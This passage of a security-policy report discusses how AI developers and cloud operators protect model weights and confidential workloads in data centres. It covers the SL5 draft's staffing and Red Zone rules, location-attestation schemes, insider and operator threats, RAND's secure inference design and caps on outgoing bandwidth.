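DDRop leaves guards less time to respond because it takes only minutes to install. They therefore need to inspect the racks after an alarm, even if they have caught the intruder or found the room empty.

Alarms do not stop a technician who has permission to be there. Requiring a second person to be present makes it harder for that technician to tamper unseen, but only if the second person understands the repair well enough to notice an extra part. The two might also collude, so NIST's catalogue of security controls suggests rotating people who share such duties. Suppose a spy agency has recruited two of a site's 100 technicians, and managers pair everyone at random each day. The two have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired on a given day, so they would wait 99 days on average. That delay is a serious obstacle for a criminal in a hurry, but not for an agency that can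 spend years on an operation.

The two-person rule also doubles the labour needed for repairs. A company that opened 99 racks a day for an hour each would need 198 staff-hours instead of 99.

### Commercial data centres and the SL5 draft

Large cloud companies already guard their buildings well. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and says that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. Google also physically destroys retired storage media. A stranger is unlikely to walk in and attach an interposer, so the main concern is people who already have access.

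The SL5 draft goes further, especially in its requirements for staff. It puts every system with network access to protected models in a Red Zone, built to the standards for US government rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and all equipment uses wired connections. Every entrance has interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person following the first.

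Only "custodians", the highest of five staff levels, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must escort everyone else, including equipment vendors, and log what they do. Custodians fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, attend interviews, and repeat the screening every 13 months. They also accept restrictions on their activities after leaving the job. At least one custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

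Cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive servers out of a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit. Government secure rooms need this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for encrypted traffic too. The conduit makes it harder to record ciphertext for later decryption or to attach a device to the line.

The draft lets a company's own security chief certify that a site meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification means much compared with government approval, and whether the most sensitive servers need their own rack, room or building.

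In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) informally estimated that most leading AI developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. Some still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which data centre guards cannot protect. Developers may have improved since then.

### Reported thefts and insider cases

There appears to be no well-known public case of someone physically stealing model weights or customer data from an AI data centre. The Chicago robbers mentioned earlier took ordinary server equipment. Thiergart describes a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design, which shows that insiders do steal AI secrets. However, that case did not involve tampering with a server, and better data centre locks would probably not have prevented it.

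The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened. IAPS points out that most AI companies do not have to report security incidents. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A planted interposer might also go unnoticed.

Some assessments are much more pessimistic than the public record. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated in the White House and reached the conclusion stated in the headline. That conclusion concerns what attackers could do and does not show whether any have succeeded.

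### Three questions about a distant server

A remote customer needs to know whether the hardware is genuine, runs the right software, and is in a guarded place. Ordinary attestation addresses only the first two.

A server can pass one of these checks and fail another. If a genuine server runs approved software in someone's garage, it passes the first two checks, but its owner can attach an interposer to it. Altered software may also be running on a genuine server in a well-guarded building.

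The third answer also affects the other two, because an attacker who steals a key with TEE.fail can forge the report that those two depend on. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects turned to location checks after learning of the attack.

A signature can show that a company claims a machine, but customers still have to trust the company to guard it. Intel says that platform owners can demonstrate which machines they control "and thereby their physical protection", but physical protection does not follow automatically from control.

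### Location checks and the trust they require

*Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that develops technology for the Ethereum blockchain, uses "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that a confidential workload is running on a known provider's hardware. An alliance of companies uses the same name for its registry of machines. Most of these "location checks" compare a server's attestation report with a record or certificate from someone who claims to know where the server is, rather than measuring its position.

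The simplest method is an approved list of processors known to be in secure places. Customers refuse to send secrets to any processor not on the list. This method is strict, but somebody has to compile the list and remove processors that move.

Google publishes such a record for its own servers. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes the check for a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor:

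1. The virtual machine produces an attestation report that includes a fresh random number.
2. The customer verifies Intel's signatures and reads the host's unique identifier from its certificate.
3. The customer looks up that identifier in Google's public registry, which returns a location and the date when Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates.
4. The customer checks that the report also contains a fingerprint of the virtual machine's project, zone and number, so that nobody can substitute another machine's report.

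In Google's example, the registry returns "us-central1" and a date in February 2026. It doesn't name a building or confirm that the host is still there. Flashbots has adopted the check anyway because it is available now and can distinguish a Google host from one in "someone's basement".

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements would let any hosting company do something similar. The hosting company keeps an inventory of its processors' permanent numbers and signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. The statement refers to the machine by an identifier that also appears in the machine's attestation reports. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. The signer does not have to be the owner, so customers have to decide whose signature they accept.

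These statements can become outdated. The format has no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend a shorter period. If an owner resets a machine before selling it, the machine gets a new identifier and the old statement no longer applies. A thief would not reset it, and Flashbots warns that a stolen machine could then keep passing the check until the statement expires or the owner takes other action.

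Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a method that also checks the host's software. It combines the processor's attestation with that of the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM):

1. The server starts, and its TPM records fingerprints of the host software.
2. The TPM locks a signing key so that it works only if those fingerprints match an approved set. The cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to it.
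3. The confidential virtual machine includes a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key in its own report.
4. The customer sends fresh random numbers to both and checks that the two reports refer to the same key and the same start-up software.

This protocol is meant to defeat a proxy attack, in which someone runs the workload at home but uses TPM responses from a real cloud server. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved the protocol secure under certain assumptions, including that the cloud company does not physically attack its own servers. The protocol also requires cloud companies to give customers access to the TPM, which many do not.

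The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies on witnesses instead. According to zkVerify (2025), one of its members, several members check and sign each entry in a registry that links processors to the facilities where they run. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* also lists Secret Network and Phala Network as members. The alliance helps when a hosting company will not sign anything itself. However, somebody has to verify every processor, which the Ritual engineer says does not scale. The alliance also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but had not deployed either when the engineer wrote the post.

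Measuring a server's location is possible, but imprecise. Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) mentions rough location estimates as a research direction. One option is to time a server's replies. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a server that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. Timing could therefore rule out another continent, but not a building next to the data centre.

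| Check | Whom the customer trusts | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Whoever keeps the list | A processor may have moved |
| Google's registry | Google | Google's own staff |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The signer and the owner | Theft before the statement expires; no check of host software |
| Combined TPM and processor reports | The cloud company and the chip makers | Physical attack by the cloud company |
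| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several member companies and the host | Changes after the witnesses leave |

### When the operator is the attacker

Location checks work well against a hobbyist who extracts a key from a second-hand server and uses it to forge a report. The report contains that server's identifier, which is not in the cloud company's records, so the customer rejects the report.

Registry checks do not detect an attack by a technician inside the cloud company, because the target server is already in the registry and an interposer does not change its identifier. If the technician extracts the server's attestation key, it can be used to forge reports that carry the registered identifier. A computer outside the data centre could then pass a check against Google's registry, for example, until Intel revoked the key.

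If the cloud company itself is the attacker, the customer is relying on evidence that the attacker provides. Rezabek and colleagues accept this, arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. The Ritual engineer quotes a similar point from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

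That argument is convincing about company policy, but less so about a few administrators acting secretly or a government order that forbids the company to tell anyone. The Ritual engineer cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023. This is a poor example, because such letters cover only certain customer records, and the government would need some other legal power to force a company to tamper with a server. The general concern is still valid, particularly for customers in other countries.

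Using several cloud companies reduces only some risks. A customer who runs the same calculation at three companies can compare the answers and notice if one has altered its result. But if all three hold the same secret, an attacker can choose whichever is easiest to infiltrate.

Anthropic describes confidential inference as an arrangement in which model owners and data owners need not trust the company that hosts the service. With current server hardware, relying on location checks means giving up part of that aim. Customers learn which company they have to trust, but that company can still read their data if it is willing to attack its own machines.

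### RAND's secure inference data centre

Another approach is to design the whole building around the model it protects, as RAND proposed in August 2026 for sites that only run finished models. The design relies on partitioning, one-way links and mathematical proof.

Partitioning divides the site's systems into separate areas, so a break-in at the part that receives requests does not necessarily expose the weights. The design connects these areas with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. One common type is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker cannot send commands back over such a link to the transmitting side, whatever software they control.

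An inference service still needs traffic in both directions, because prompts come in and answers go out. A pair of diodes can separate the two flows, but the outgoing flow could still carry stolen weights disguised as answers. RAND therefore also calls for formally verified protocols between the areas, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that each protocol follows its specification. It wants components with as few features as possible, partly because simpler designs are easier to verify. A proof of this kind covers only what the specification describes, so it would not rule out a probe attached to a circuit board.

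RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make these sites unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND says operators can build them today, but it means that the technology exists, since it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. A year earlier, Thiergart had asked whether running models for users would be possible at all under SL5, and RAND concludes that it is, but only for a narrow set of users.

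### Caps on outgoing bandwidth

The SL5 draft limits what a network intruder can take by capping how fast data can leave. It requires all servers with direct access to the weights to be in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit within a single building. Hardware at each enclave's boundary enforces the cap, so an attacker who controls every server inside still cannot raise it.

The table shows how long a thief using the entire connection would take to copy a 1-terabyte model under different caps. It also shows how much text the connection could carry, at about 4 bytes per token (a word or part of a word).

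| Cap | Text it can carry | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 3,100 tokens per second | 2.5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 31,000 tokens per second | 93 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 310,000 tokens per second | 9 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 31 million tokens per second | 2.2 hours |

A research site that sends out only summaries could work with the lowest cap, but a popular public service would need a looser one, which might allow the model to be copied out within days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest shrinking the outputs, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining results before they cross the boundary.

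A cap also has to cover every route by which data can leave. IAPS warns that thieves can move weights out through management networks or covert channels as well as the main network. A cap on customer traffic would not limit a separate connection to the servers' management controllers. Even a cap that covers every route does little to protect keys.

It also does not affect someone who carries out a component. A technician who takes ten minutes to leave the building with a 30-terabyte drive moves data at an average of 400 gigabits per second. An interposer can also store its recording on the device itself, without using the site's network. Protecting against these cases requires encryption, searches and a second person.

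The cap may even increase this risk. Any larger transfer between Weight Enclaves has to travel on encrypted physical media, so staff would regularly have a legitimate reason to carry drives holding weights out of the building. The company would have to send the keys separately and keep track of every drive. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the restriction may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. They mention the idea of synchronising the sites once a day by delivering drives.

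### Whether companies can reach SL5 without government help

Companies can buy shielded rooms, interlocking doors and bandwidth limiters themselves. The main disagreement is whether they can also identify a spy among their own staff.

Thiergart and colleagues call their five staff levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether that is enough for SL5. Private investigators can use only sources they can lawfully access, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees. Thiergart and colleagues suggest in their draft that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation. Government cooperation could also give companies access to stronger network encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories.

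In the 2025 talk, Thiergart went further, saying that SL5, unlike the lower levels, will require industry and government to work together. But Thiergart argued that existing government methods would not suit AI companies, because clearances take too long, many important engineers are not US citizens, dividing information into strict compartments would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary.

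IAPS argues for government involvement on economic grounds. A stolen model can harm national security and other companies as well as its developer, so developers have too little reason to pay for protection on their own. IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centres, public research funding and the sharing of information about incidents. It also says that government involvement would not guarantee success, because foreign attackers frequently breach high-security government systems.

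The standard that IAPS wants is not yet finished. The July 2026 NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson analyses threats and gaps but gives only basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation has compared existing general standards with the needs of data centres that train advanced models for a single owner. It notes that the problem becomes much more complicated with other kinds of ownership and use, which an ordinary cloud has.

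Nobody appears to have published a total cost for an SL5 site, but the staffing rules alone are expensive. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or between eight and nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. Slower research may be a bigger drawback than the expense. To limit the slowdown, the SL5 task force wants companies to prepare the buildings and hardware now, so that they could switch to full SL5 operation within six months if they decided to. IAPS agrees that building in security from the start is cheaper than adding it later.

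The case for government help is therefore strongest in vetting and threat intelligence, where companies lack legal powers and information. But closer government involvement would give customers who fear that government less reason to trust the site, even if it kept out foreign spies.
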